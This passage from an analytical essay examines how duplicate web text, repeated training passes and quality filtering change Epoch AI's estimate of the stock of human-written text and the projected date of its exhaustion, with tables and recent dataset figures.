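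The high value is 0.6, from FineWeb's global rule, after an adjustment for repeat visits. Keeping one copy per address removed 71.5% of FineWeb's tokens after per-snapshot deduplication. If it would have removed the same share of the original 36T, about 10.3T would have remained. Global deduplication left 4T:

1 − 4 ÷ 10.3 ≈ 0.61

The 4T may also include several versions of pages that changed over time, whereas a count of addresses includes each page once. That would make 0.6 an underestimate, while MinHash's false matches would make it an overestimate.

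The table also gives the equivalent fractions for a stock that counts every capture.

| | What counts as a copy | d for a count of addresses | d for a count of captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Identical text | 0.15 (Dolma) | 0.67 (Olmo 3) |
| Middle | Near-duplicates within a snapshot, plus repeat visits if the stock includes them | 0.45 (FineWeb) | 0.84 (FineWeb) |
| High | Near-duplicates across all snapshots | 0.6 (FineWeb, adjusted) | 0.89 (FineWeb) |

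The middle value is the best single choice for Epoch AI's 2024 stock, because two errors affect it in opposite directions and neither has been measured. Google's index is roughly 100 times the size of a snapshot, so it should contain a larger share of near-duplicates. But Google also groups similar pages, so the page count may already leave out many of them.

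## Are duplicates and repeated training passes counted twice?

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast probably counts some repetition twice. It leaves many copies in the stock and then multiplies the stock by 3 to 5 to allow for several training passes. If a page appears at four addresses, a model already trains on it four times in one pass. The forecast then adds the value of further passes as though the four copies were different texts.

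The size of the error depends on how often a model can usefully read the same text. At a duplicate fraction of 0.45, the published effective stock of 400T tokens falls to between 220T and 360T. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support a figure in the lower part of that range.

### The 2023 law for repeated text

The estimate of the gain from training for multiple epochs comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters for up to 1,500 epochs, mostly on parts of C4. They compared the models by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

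Training on the same data a few times did little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

To turn such results into a law, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each further reading of a text is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. Adding up all the readings gives, to a close approximation:

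D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would train the model equally well. R* is a constant that sets how fast repetition loses its value. A fit to 182 of the training runs put R* at 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the unique text, and 16 passes are worth 10.6 times. No number of passes can be worth more than 16.4 times.

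Because U counts unique tokens, a forecaster should apply the gain from repeated passes to the unique stock. C4 comes from a single snapshot, so it lacks the repeat visits to the same pages found in the wider archive. Muennighoff and colleagues tested a small model on C4 and on a more strictly deduplicated version, and the best number of epochs was 59 for both.

The law cannot describe cases where repeating data makes a model worse. Models got worse in some runs with heavy repetition, but Muennighoff and colleagues left most of those runs out of the fit, reasoning that a developer could stop training earlier.

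### How 15 became 5

The range of 3 to 15 that Villalobos and colleagues took from this work probably comes from two versions of the fit. The main version gives 15.39 for R*, while a version that ignores the diminishing value of extra parameters gives 2.92 and fits slightly less well. If the range does come from these fits, the true maximums are 16.4 and 3.9, because the first pass counts too.

Under the main version, a gain of 15 would take about 38 passes, a gain of 5 (Epoch AI's cap) would take 5.6, and a gain of 3 would take 3.1.

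### A 100T stock with four copies of everything

A stock of 100T tokens with a duplicate fraction of 0.75 holds 25T tokens of unique text, in four copies on average. For now, suppose every text has exactly four copies.

Multiplying the whole stock by 5 gives an effective stock of 500T, but removing duplicates before multiplying gives 125T. The 500T figure implies 5.6 passes over four copies of each text, so a model would train on each text about 22 times, compared with 5.6 times for the 125T figure.

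Under the law, 25T of unique text can never be equivalent to more than 410T, so 500T is impossible. The table compares the two ways of applying the law.

| Passes over the 100T | Readings of each text | Value if all 100T were unique | Value of the 25T that is unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100T | 93T |
| 2 | 8 | 197T | 166T |
| 4 | 16 | 373T | 265T |
| 5.6 | 22.5 | 500T | 315T |

Leaving duplicates in the stock causes only a small error by itself, since one pass over the stock is equivalent to 93T tokens and the raw count is 100T. The large error comes from then multiplying the raw count to account for repeated training passes.

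The corrected figure depends on what the cap of 5 is meant to limit. It is 125T if the cap limits how often a model reads each text, and 315T if it limits only the number of passes over the stock. The 315T figure requires all the text to remain useful for 22 readings.

### Can a model use 22 readings?

More recent work suggests that 22 readings is optimistic. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and found that the 2023 law underestimates the loss after many passes. The error was largest when the model was large compared with the amount of unique text. Their alternative law treats repeated tokens as useful but adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra passes and to the ratio of parameters to unique tokens.

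The two laws give different model sizes and numbers of epochs. In one test with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computing power, the 2023 law gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, which resulted in a perplexity of 19.3. The law from Lovelace and colleagues gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, which lowered perplexity to 17.7.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition more directly. They compared each run on repeated text with models of the same size trained for one epoch on different amounts of text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half a fresh token after about five epochs in models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300 tokens per parameter.

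These figures translate into gains that a forecaster can use:

5 epochs: 1 + 4 × ½ = 3

10 epochs: 1 + 9 × ½ = 5.5

Epoch AI's range of 3 to 5 therefore still looks reasonable, but reaching it takes more passes than the 2023 law implies. Values above 5 have much less support. At 20 tokens per parameter or fewer, models trained for 16 passes ended with a higher loss than models of the same size after even the shortest single-pass run.

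The best number of passes over the text also depends on model size. When Chai and Xiong held the unique text at 1 billion tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the text in proportion to the model, the best number on web text stayed at about 4. Exhaustion is more like the first experiment, because models keep growing but the text doesn't, so each larger model would get less out of repetition.

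Better training settings can offset some of the overfitting that repeated data causes. Chai and Xiong did not use weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and makes overfitting less likely. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times the standard value cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Larger models need more weight decay. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the best value was 3.2 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for a 300-million-parameter model, compared with a usual 0.1. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports further gains from changing the batch size and packing the text into new sequences at each epoch.

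*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests. Its models had 12.6 billion parameters, and each was trained on 252 billion tokens, counting repeats, and scored on 22 tasks. One pass over the full text gave a score of 0.550, and ten passes over a tenth as much text gave 0.489. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 0.523, which recovered more than half the difference. Ten passes can therefore work fairly well at that size, but nobody has published a similar test on a model as large as those in the exhaustion forecasts.

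### Most texts once, a few hundreds of times

Some texts on the web have far more copies than others. In 5.6 passes over C4, a model would train on the wedding passage more than 340,000 times, but on a text without copies only five or six times.

Suppose the 25T of unique text consists of three groups. The table applies the 2023 law to each group separately. The results are only a rough guide because the law comes from experiments that repeated whole datasets.

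| Unique text | Copies of each text | Tokens in the stock | Readings in 5.6 passes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20T | 1 | 20T | 5.6 | 100T |
| 4T | 5 | 20T | 28 | 55T |
| 1T | 60 | 60T | 338 | 16T |
| 25T | 4 on average | 100T | 22.5 on average | 171T |

The value drops from 315T to 171T, although the average number of copies is the same. The 1T in the last group takes up 60% of the training time but supplies less than a tenth of the value. Even a single pass over this stock is worth only 54T, so a raw count of 100T is almost double the correct figure.

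The true value could be lower still, because heavily repeated text can make a model worse at predicting other text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of those tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small sample repeated many times. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model did about as well as one half its size.

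Intermediate numbers of repeats did the most damage, while a few repeats or a very large number did little. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in the intermediate range, a model can just about memorise the repeated text but uses much of its capacity to do so. With 3% repeated data, the worst number of repeats lowered a model's overall performance to that of a model about 15% smaller, and its ability to copy a passage it had just seen to that of a model a third of the size.

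This need not contradict the finding that four passes are almost harmless, because the two experiments repeated text in different ways. Chai and Xiong point out that a tiny sample repeated 100 times provides very little unique text per parameter, while four passes over a whole dataset provide much more. They also tested uneven repetition with everything else held constant. Two groups of models were trained on the same number of unique tokens and the same number of repeats, but one group's repeats came from a smaller part of the text. That group had a slightly higher loss.

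The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. Repeating code, which is more predictable than prose, made models worse after fewer repeats than repeating books did. Templates and boilerplate are also predictable, so models may gain little from training again on much of the text that the web repeats most.

Copies of a text on the web often differ slightly, so they might be more useful than exact repeats. Chai and Xiong imitated this variation by splitting the same text into different tokens on each training pass. This removed most of the harm from 16 passes, but made results worse at four passes or fewer.

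### Natural copies compared with deliberate passes

Fang and colleagues studied the duplicates that web datasets actually contain. They started with DCLM-baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens and still includes many duplicates because its builders deduplicated it in separate parts. They drew samples in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens of each.

| How they chose the sample | Average score on 22 tasks |
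|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of copies as a whole | 34.1 |
| Remove near-duplicates from the whole dataset, then sample | 41.7 |
| Sample at random | 44.4 |
| Take one copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 |

The top row keeps the natural pattern of copies, and it did worst by a wide margin. The random sample was too small to contain many copies, but documents with many copies were more likely to be included in it. Its good score and the even better score in the last row are consistent with the assumption behind TxT360's weights that frequently copied documents tend to be good. A developer benefits from choosing those documents but not from keeping all their copies.

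The poor score also suggests that copies already in the data help a model less than deliberate repeated passes do. Fang and colleagues found that 83% of a large version of DCLM-baseline was duplicate. At that rate, the worst sample held about 23 billion tokens of unique text, in six copies on average. By the 2023 law, six even passes over that text are worth about 120 billion fresh tokens, so the model should have lost little. But it scored 7.6 points below the model trained on deduplicated text, whereas five even passes lowered scores by less than 2 points in the tests with 12.6 billion parameters.

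Some repetition is still useful when text is scarce. In another test, Fang and colleagues started from 280 billion tokens, including naturally occurring duplicates, and chose how often to include each document. Including each document about three times gave a score of 40.4, and including better documents up to five times gave 41.2. Part of the improvement over 34.1 comes from the larger pool having about twice as much unique text as the original sample.

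### The effect on Epoch AI's stock

Epoch AI's 400T is about 102T of good text multiplied by 3.9, the gain from repeated training passes. Under the 2023 law, that gain takes 4.2 passes. The table shows the 400T corrected for the low, middle and high duplicate fractions that apply to a count of web addresses, assuming that good text is duplicated as often as the rest.

| Duplicate fraction | Gain of 3.9 on unique text only | Every copy counted as another reading |
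|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 340T | 390T |
| 0.45 | 220T | 360T |
| 0.6 | 160T | 330T |

The two columns differ only in how many times the model trains on each distinct text. At a duplicate fraction of 0.45, the average is 4.2 times in the middle column and 7.7 in the last. A developer could get the same 360T by removing the duplicates and making 7.7 passes over what remains.

Those 7.7 passes would be worth much less according to Chai and Xiong's measurements. For a model trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens would be worth half as much as fresh ones, so the gain would be 4.3 and the effective stock about 240T. These estimates are extrapolated from small models trained without weight decay, and better settings might raise them. But they would be lower for any developer who left the copies in, because some text is copied more than other text.

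Applying the gain from repeated epochs to the unique stock is therefore the better rule for a forecast, even though it ignores some value from extra readings. At the middle duplicate fraction, this rule cuts the effective stock by 45%, the same percentage as it would without that gain.

### If unfiltered text wins, should a forecast discard anything?

Both corrections assume that a developer is better off without some of the text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that, with enough computing power, no filter tested did better than unfiltered Common Crawl.

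They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from a 240T-token archive of Common Crawl text and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept about half of the tokens, the RefinedWeb filters kept 13%, and the full DCLM-baseline process kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for many epochs and compared the lowest loss the models could reach with each version.

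Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, large enough models often improved, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared in the same document.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports that, for models trained on captioned images, keeping the top 10–20% of the data worked best with little computing power, while keeping the top 40% worked best with 20 times as much. With more computing power, the model had to repeat the smaller set too often.

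Fang and colleagues found that, with computing power held fixed, ten passes over DCLM-baseline beat one pass over a RefinedWeb dataset ten times its size. This seems to contradict the result from Mohri and colleagues, but they kept training for as long as it helped instead of fixing the computing power. Fang and colleagues expected the less strictly filtered dataset to do better if text became much scarcer than computing power.

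Unfiltered text overtakes filtered text only at a level of compute too high to change the quality fraction in Epoch AI's forecast. After repeating the experiment with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues projected that training on the full 240T archive would beat training on text selected by RefinedWeb's filters at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 20 times the roughly 5 × 10²⁸ operations that Villalobos and colleagues expect a training run to use when the text runs out, so filtering should still help then.

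The result is also weak evidence about duplicates. A small random sample of Common Crawl contains few copies, and Mohri and colleagues say that duplication probably played little part in their experiments. Their strictest filter included deduplication, but they did not test that step separately. Moreover, a badly written page may contain a fact that appears nowhere else, while an exact copy adds nothing new. The study is therefore a reason to consider a higher quality fraction in the long run, but not a lower duplicate fraction.

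Even if the quality fraction were 1, tokens would not all be equally valuable. The unfiltered sample was almost eight times the size of its RefinedWeb version, and training on it gave a somewhat lower loss, so the extra text helped. But counting every raw token as equal to a filtered one would raise Epoch AI's effective stock fivefold, and the experiment does not support an increase that large.

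## How many years does the exhaustion date move?

At the growth rates in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, correcting for duplicates brings the exhaustion date forward by about nine months. This assumes a duplicate fraction of 0.45, the middle value for a count of web addresses. The low value of 0.15 moves the date by about two months, and the high value of 0.6 by about 13 months.

Since 2024, the largest known training datasets have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. If that continues, exhaustion will come several years later than forecast, and the same correction for duplication will move the date by about two years.

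### From a duplicate fraction to a number of years

A forecast starts from a gap between the dataset size, D, and the stock, S. In orders of magnitude, the gap is log₁₀(S/D). Every year it shrinks by the growth of dataset size, g, minus the growth of the stock, s:

Years to exhaustion = log₁₀(S/D) ÷ (g − s)

Removing a duplicate fraction d multiplies the stock by (1 − d), which narrows the gap by log₁₀(1/(1 − d)). The date therefore comes earlier by:

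Shift in years = log₁₀(1/(1 − d)) ÷ (g − s)

Villalobos and colleagues estimate g at 0.38, with an interval of 0.27 to 0.48. The midpoint of their range for stock growth is 5% a year, which makes s about 0.02. The gap therefore closes by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. Halving the stock narrows the gap by 0.30, which moves the exhaustion date about 0.8 years earlier (0.30 ÷ 0.36).

The table gives the shift in years for other duplicate fractions. These shifts were calculated by putting Epoch AI's growth rates into the formula; Epoch AI has not published them.

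| Duplicate fraction | Slow growth (0.27) | Central growth (0.38) | Fast growth (0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.90 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The stock's growth rate has little effect on how far the exhaustion date moves. Halving the stock moves the date 0.79 years earlier if the stock doesn't grow and 0.89 years earlier if it grows 10% a year.

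If the same fraction of tokens is removed, the size of the stock doesn't affect how far the exhaustion date moves. Halving a stock of 510T tokens moves the date by as many years as halving a stock of 130T, although the two stocks run out on different dates.

### Checking the formula against the 2024 paper

Villalobos and colleagues describe how their date would respond to three other changes, and the formula comes close to their answers.

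- **Fivefold overtraining** raises the demand for text by √5, or 0.35 orders of magnitude. The formula gives a date 1.0 years earlier, and the paper also gives one year.
- **Instant messages** would add 50% to the stock. The formula gives a delay of 0.5 years, and the paper gives less than one year.
- **Closed platforms and messages together** could raise the stock to 3,000T tokens. The paper gives a delay of about a year and a half. The formula gives 1.3 years if the indexed web holds 1,000T tokens, and 2.1 years if it holds the median of 510T. The first is probably the intended comparison, because the paper treats the three sources as similar in size.

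The formula assumes steady growth. Growth in the paper's compute-based projection slows after about 2030, so the formula understates the shift for dates well into the 2030s.

### The 2022 forecast was more sensitive

In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that language datasets doubled every 15.8 months, or grew by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. The stock grew by 7% a year, or 0.03 orders of magnitude, so the gap between them closed by 0.20 a year. Halving the stock removes 0.30 orders of magnitude, which would have moved the exhaustion date about 1.5 years earlier (0.30 ÷ 0.20). If 75% of the stock had been duplicates, removing them would have moved the date three years earlier.

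These results again come from the formula, since the 2022 paper has no such test. The paper's interval for the doubling time was 11.2 to 20.9 months, so halving the stock could move the exhaustion date 1.0 to 2.1 years earlier.

Under the historical projection, halving the stock would have moved the median exhaustion date for general text from mid-2032 to the end of 2030 or the start of 2031. The compute-based projection put exhaustion in 2040, and halving the stock would have moved that date further because dataset growth would have slowed by then.

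### Copies on both sides

Everything so far assumes that the stock contains duplicates and the training datasets do not. If both contain the same share, removing the copies shrinks both by the same factor and the date stays where it was. With d_S as the duplicate fraction of the stock and d_D as that of the training datasets, the full formula is:

Shift in years = log₁₀[(1 − d_D)/(1 − d_S)] ÷ (g − s)

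A positive result means an earlier date. The table uses the central growth rates.

| Duplicate fraction of training datasets | Stock, 0.15 | Stock, 0.45 | Stock, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 years earlier | 0.7 earlier | 1.1 earlier |
| 0.2 | 0.1 later | 0.5 earlier | 0.8 earlier |
| 0.45 | 0.5 later | No change | 0.4 earlier |
| 0.75 | 1.5 later | 1.0 later | 0.6 later |

Readers using this table need to measure both fractions by the same rule. Under the strict rule, for example, about three-quarters of FineWeb's published 15T tokens are copies, and the matching fraction for a count of web addresses is 0.6. If every large training dataset resembled FineWeb, counting only unique text would move the projected exhaustion date about seven months later.

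Llama 3 is closer to the top row. Its training set, at 15T tokens, was the largest of known size in the 2024 forecast. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes three rounds of deduplication for its web text. Meta kept only the latest version of the page at each URL, used MinHash to remove near-duplicates across the whole dataset, and deleted lines that appeared more than six times in any batch of 30 million documents. Few accidental copies could have survived these steps, so the correction to the stock applies almost in full for Llama 3.

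A more recent example is Beam, an open-weight model from the AI company Reflection. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection started with 245 billion web pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers. Removing exact text duplicates left 97 billion. The English and technical pages among them held 111 trillion tokens, and removing near-duplicates cut that by 53%, to 52.7 trillion.

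Reflection removed near-duplicates separately within each subject area, so two copies of a page could both stay if the software filed one under mathematics and the other under science. Beam's web text is still strictly deduplicated by the field's standards.

Beam also shows how easily a forecaster could pick the wrong number for demand. The model trained on 23.8T tokens, but only 13.7T of them were unique; the other 42% were repeats. Reflection deliberately repeated the better material, so the average token in its code collection appears 2.3 times and the average token of English web text 1.5 times.

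That is almost the same as the middle duplicate fraction for the stock, but the two don't cancel out, because Epoch AI already allows for repeated passes when it multiplies the stock by 3 to 5. The 23.8T figure should be compared with a stock that includes the gain from repetition, and the 13.7T figure with one that leaves it out. In both cases the copies in the stock have no counterpart in Beam's dataset, so removing them brings the date forward by the full 0.7 years.

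Other developers deduplicate strictly too. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small Chinese and English model whose developers removed duplicates among tens of billions of documents, then looked for repeated passages of any length inside them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six fully open models. Much of their natural text comes from TxT360, a globally deduplicated collection.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) is an exception. It combined DCLM-baseline with the educational part of FineWeb without removing near-duplicates shared by the two, but the resulting dataset has only about 450 billion tokens. Forecasts of exhaustion depend on the largest datasets, and among those with published methods, strict deduplication followed by deliberate repetition now seems to be common.

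Changes in deduplication practices could also distort the estimated growth rate of training datasets. If the duplicate fraction of large datasets had fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 over ten years, unique text would have grown 0.026 orders of magnitude a year faster than the reported totals. That would shift the 2028 date by only a few months.

### How duplicates compare with the other unknowns

The same arithmetic converts every other uncertainty in the 2024 forecast into years. For dataset growth, the table is based on the assumptions that the largest dataset in 2024 had 10T tokens and that the effective stock was 330T.

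| Uncertainty | Range | Spread in the exhaustion date |
|---|---|---|
| Raw stock of the indexed web | 130T to 2,100T tokens | 3.4 years |
| Growth of dataset size | 0.27 to 0.48 orders of magnitude a year | 2.8 years |
| Quality fraction | 10% to 40% | 1.7 years |
| Overtraining | None to fivefold | 1.0 years |
| Share of the web that is in English | 45% or 20% | 1.0 years |
| Duplicate fraction of the stock | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.9 years |
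| Gain from several epochs | 3 to 5 | 0.6 years |

The raw stock has by far the widest range, from 130T to 2,100T. Duplicates would have to make up 94% of the text to move the date as far as the difference between those two figures does. Under the strictest rule applied to Common Crawl, which counts every repeat visit to a page as a duplicate, duplicates make up about 89%.

The row about English comes from a check in the paper's appendix. One outside estimate puts the English share of the whole web at 20%, less than half the share in Common Crawl. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the lower share would make the web 2.25 times as large, which they judge would not significantly change their conclusions. A duplicate fraction of 0.55 would shrink the stock by the same factor, so by their standard a correction for duplicates would not be significant either.

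The one reason to adjust for duplicates anyway is that they can only reduce the stock, so leaving them out shifts the whole forecast towards a later date. The raw stock could be higher or lower than the median, so its range mostly makes the date less certain.

Uncertainty about the duplicate fraction adds little to the total uncertainty in the exhaustion date. Suppose the ranges for the raw stock, the quality fraction and the duplicate fraction are independent and equally likely to contain the true values. The first two together spread the date over about 3.7 years, and adding the third widens that spread by about 3%. A forecaster who used a single duplicate fraction of 0.45 would therefore get most of the benefit of the correction.

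Beam offers new evidence about the quality fraction. Reflection's simple rules, such as limits on document length, cut the 52.7T tokens of deduplicated text to 19.5T (37%), and trained classifiers then cut it to 9.7T (18% of the deduplicated text). Both fractions are within Epoch AI's range of 10% to 40%.

The final 9.7T tokens, however, are only 9% of the 111T tokens that still contained near-duplicates. A forecaster who applied a quality fraction of 18% to text with that many near-duplicates would get a stock about twice as large as it should be and an exhaustion date 0.9 years too late.

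The best quality fraction may also increase as training runs grow. Reflection ranked the English web text that had passed its simple rules and tested how much of it to keep. The smallest models did best with the top 15% and the largest with the top 30%. Beam would train on far more text than the test models, so Reflection kept the top 45%. If the right quality fraction for a future model were 40% instead of 20%, the exhaustion date would be 0.8 years later, which would cancel the effect of a duplicate fraction of 0.5.

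Progress could also continue after the exhaustion date. In another appendix, Villalobos and colleagues fix the training data at 300T tokens and assume that developers keep enlarging their models. In that scenario, progress continues for another three to six years, though more and more slowly. Accounting for duplicates moves the exhaustion date nine months earlier, which is a small change compared with this extra period.

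### Known datasets have fallen behind the forecast

If the largest dataset had 10T tokens in 2024 and grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, it should have about 58T in 2026. None of the published sizes is that large.

Of the 2026 papers cited here, *DeepSeek-V4* reports the largest training corpus, at more than 32T tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5T and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2T. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5T. Its successor, described in *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), continued training on about 15T more tokens of mixed text and images.

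| Model | Year | Training tokens | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40T | |
| Qwen 3 | 2025 | 36T | |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5T | |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Over 32T | |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.8T | 13.7T unique |
| K2-Horizon | 2026 | Up to 22T | About 10T synthetic |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5T | Over 15T with other models' tokenizers |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2T | Some synthetic text |

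Between Llama 3 in April 2024 and DeepSeek-V4 in June 2026, the total roughly doubled from 15T to 32T, or about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. That is well below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. This estimate of the trend is crude because it uses only two datasets, and a different pair would change it. Llama 4 Scout's 40T in 2025 was well above the 24T that Epoch AI's growth rate implies for that year, but no published total has passed it since.

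The table mostly covers developers of open models, who tend to have less computing power. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their datasets, which may well be larger.

Demand for human text has grown even less than total training tokens have. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on 22T tokens, but about 10T of the family's training tokens were synthetic, which leaves roughly 12T of natural text. Epoch AI's stock includes only human-written text, so a forecaster who compares it with the full 22T overstates demand by a factor of 1.8. That error alone makes the forecast exhaustion date about 0.7 years too early.

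If the largest dataset has 32T tokens instead of 58T but growth returns to the old rate, exhaustion comes 0.7 years later than forecast. A duplicate fraction of 0.45 happens to move the date earlier by the same amount, so a forecaster who updated both numbers would end up back at 2028.

### How much text do 10²⁶ operations need?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

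At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which the 2024 forecast also uses, C operations need a dataset of D tokens:

D = √(20/6 × C) = √(20/6 × 10²⁶) ≈ 18T tokens

By the same formula, the 58T tokens that the trend implies for 2026 would take about 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many.

The 18T is a maximum only if the ratio of 20 is right, so the true number could be higher. It could also be lower because, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, which doesn't use up web text. If half of the operations went into reinforcement learning, the rest would be enough to train on 13T tokens.

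The formula's estimate of training tokens may be too low because it assumes 20 tokens per parameter, and many developers now train on far more. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8T tokens, or about 1,000 per active parameter. That run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For a run of that size, the formula gives 3.3T tokens, about a seventh of what Beam used.

| Tokens per active parameter | Dataset for 10²⁶ operations |
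|---|---|
| 20 (the 2024 forecast) | 18T |
| 60 | 32T |
| 120 | 45T |
| 1,000 (similar to Beam) | 130T |

The two middle values come from Vladimir Nesov, the LessWrong writer who also forecasts data shortages. In a reply to backslashN, he lowered his estimate of the most efficient ratio for models like Claude from 120 to 60. At 60, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about as much text as DeepSeek-V4's corpus contains.

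At Beam's ratio, developers would exhaust the text with far less computing power than Epoch AI expected. A single training run would use up an effective stock of 400T at about 10²⁷ operations, compared with 5 × 10²⁸ in the forecast. A deduplicated stock of 220T would run out at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. However, developers choose such high ratios to make models cheap to run, and the largest models probably have lower ratios.

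It is also unclear how close 10²⁶ FLOP is to the compute used in the largest training run, which the exhaustion date depends on. Kaplan wrote only about most of the year's models, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest ones, Claude Mythos and Fable, probably took more. Other companies may also use more, since Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes its training is more efficient than its rivals', according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

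Demand could also return to the 2024 trend quickly. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model, due to start training in January 2027, will take around 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. That would require 71T tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 122T at 60. The 2024 trend reaches 138T in 2027, so at the higher ratio the company's data use would be almost back on trend.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If that remains true, companies can keep improving their models without enlarging their datasets as fast as Epoch AI assumed.

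### Slower growth makes duplicates matter more

Lower initial demand postpones exhaustion but doesn't change the number of years by which duplicates move the date, because the formula for that shift doesn't include the starting level. Slower growth in demand postpones exhaustion and also makes the shift larger.

The next table starts from a dataset of 32T tokens in 2026 and an effective stock of 360T, which is Epoch AI's 2024 estimate after two years of growth at 5% a year. The two datasets from 2024 and 2026 imply a growth rate of 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. Datasets would also grow at that rate if computing power doubled every year and developers kept the number of tokens per parameter constant.

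| Yearly growth of dataset size | Years after 2026, copies included | Years after 2026, d = 0.45 | Shift for d = 0.45 | Shift for d = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 (2.4 times) | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.27 (1.9 times) | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.15 (1.4 times) | 8.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

At the slowest rate, developers would exhaust the text around 2034 if duplicates counted and around 2032 if they didn't. Both dates are later than Epoch AI's median. Counting duplicates delays exhaustion by two years at this rate, instead of nine months.

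The reason is that removing a given share of the stock shortens the wait by the same proportion in every row of the table. A duplicate fraction of 0.45 shortens it by about a quarter, and a quarter of eight years is longer than a quarter of three. The proportion increases as datasets approach the size of the stock. In 2024, when the largest dataset had 10T tokens, the same correction shortened the wait by only about a sixth.

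Slower dataset growth magnifies the effect of the other uncertainties in the stock on the exhaustion date by the same factor. At 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, the range of 130T to 2,100T tokens for the indexed web spreads the date over about nine years, and the quality range spreads it over almost five. If dataset growth fell to 5% a year, the assumed growth rate of the stock, datasets would never exhaust the stock under any rule for duplicates.
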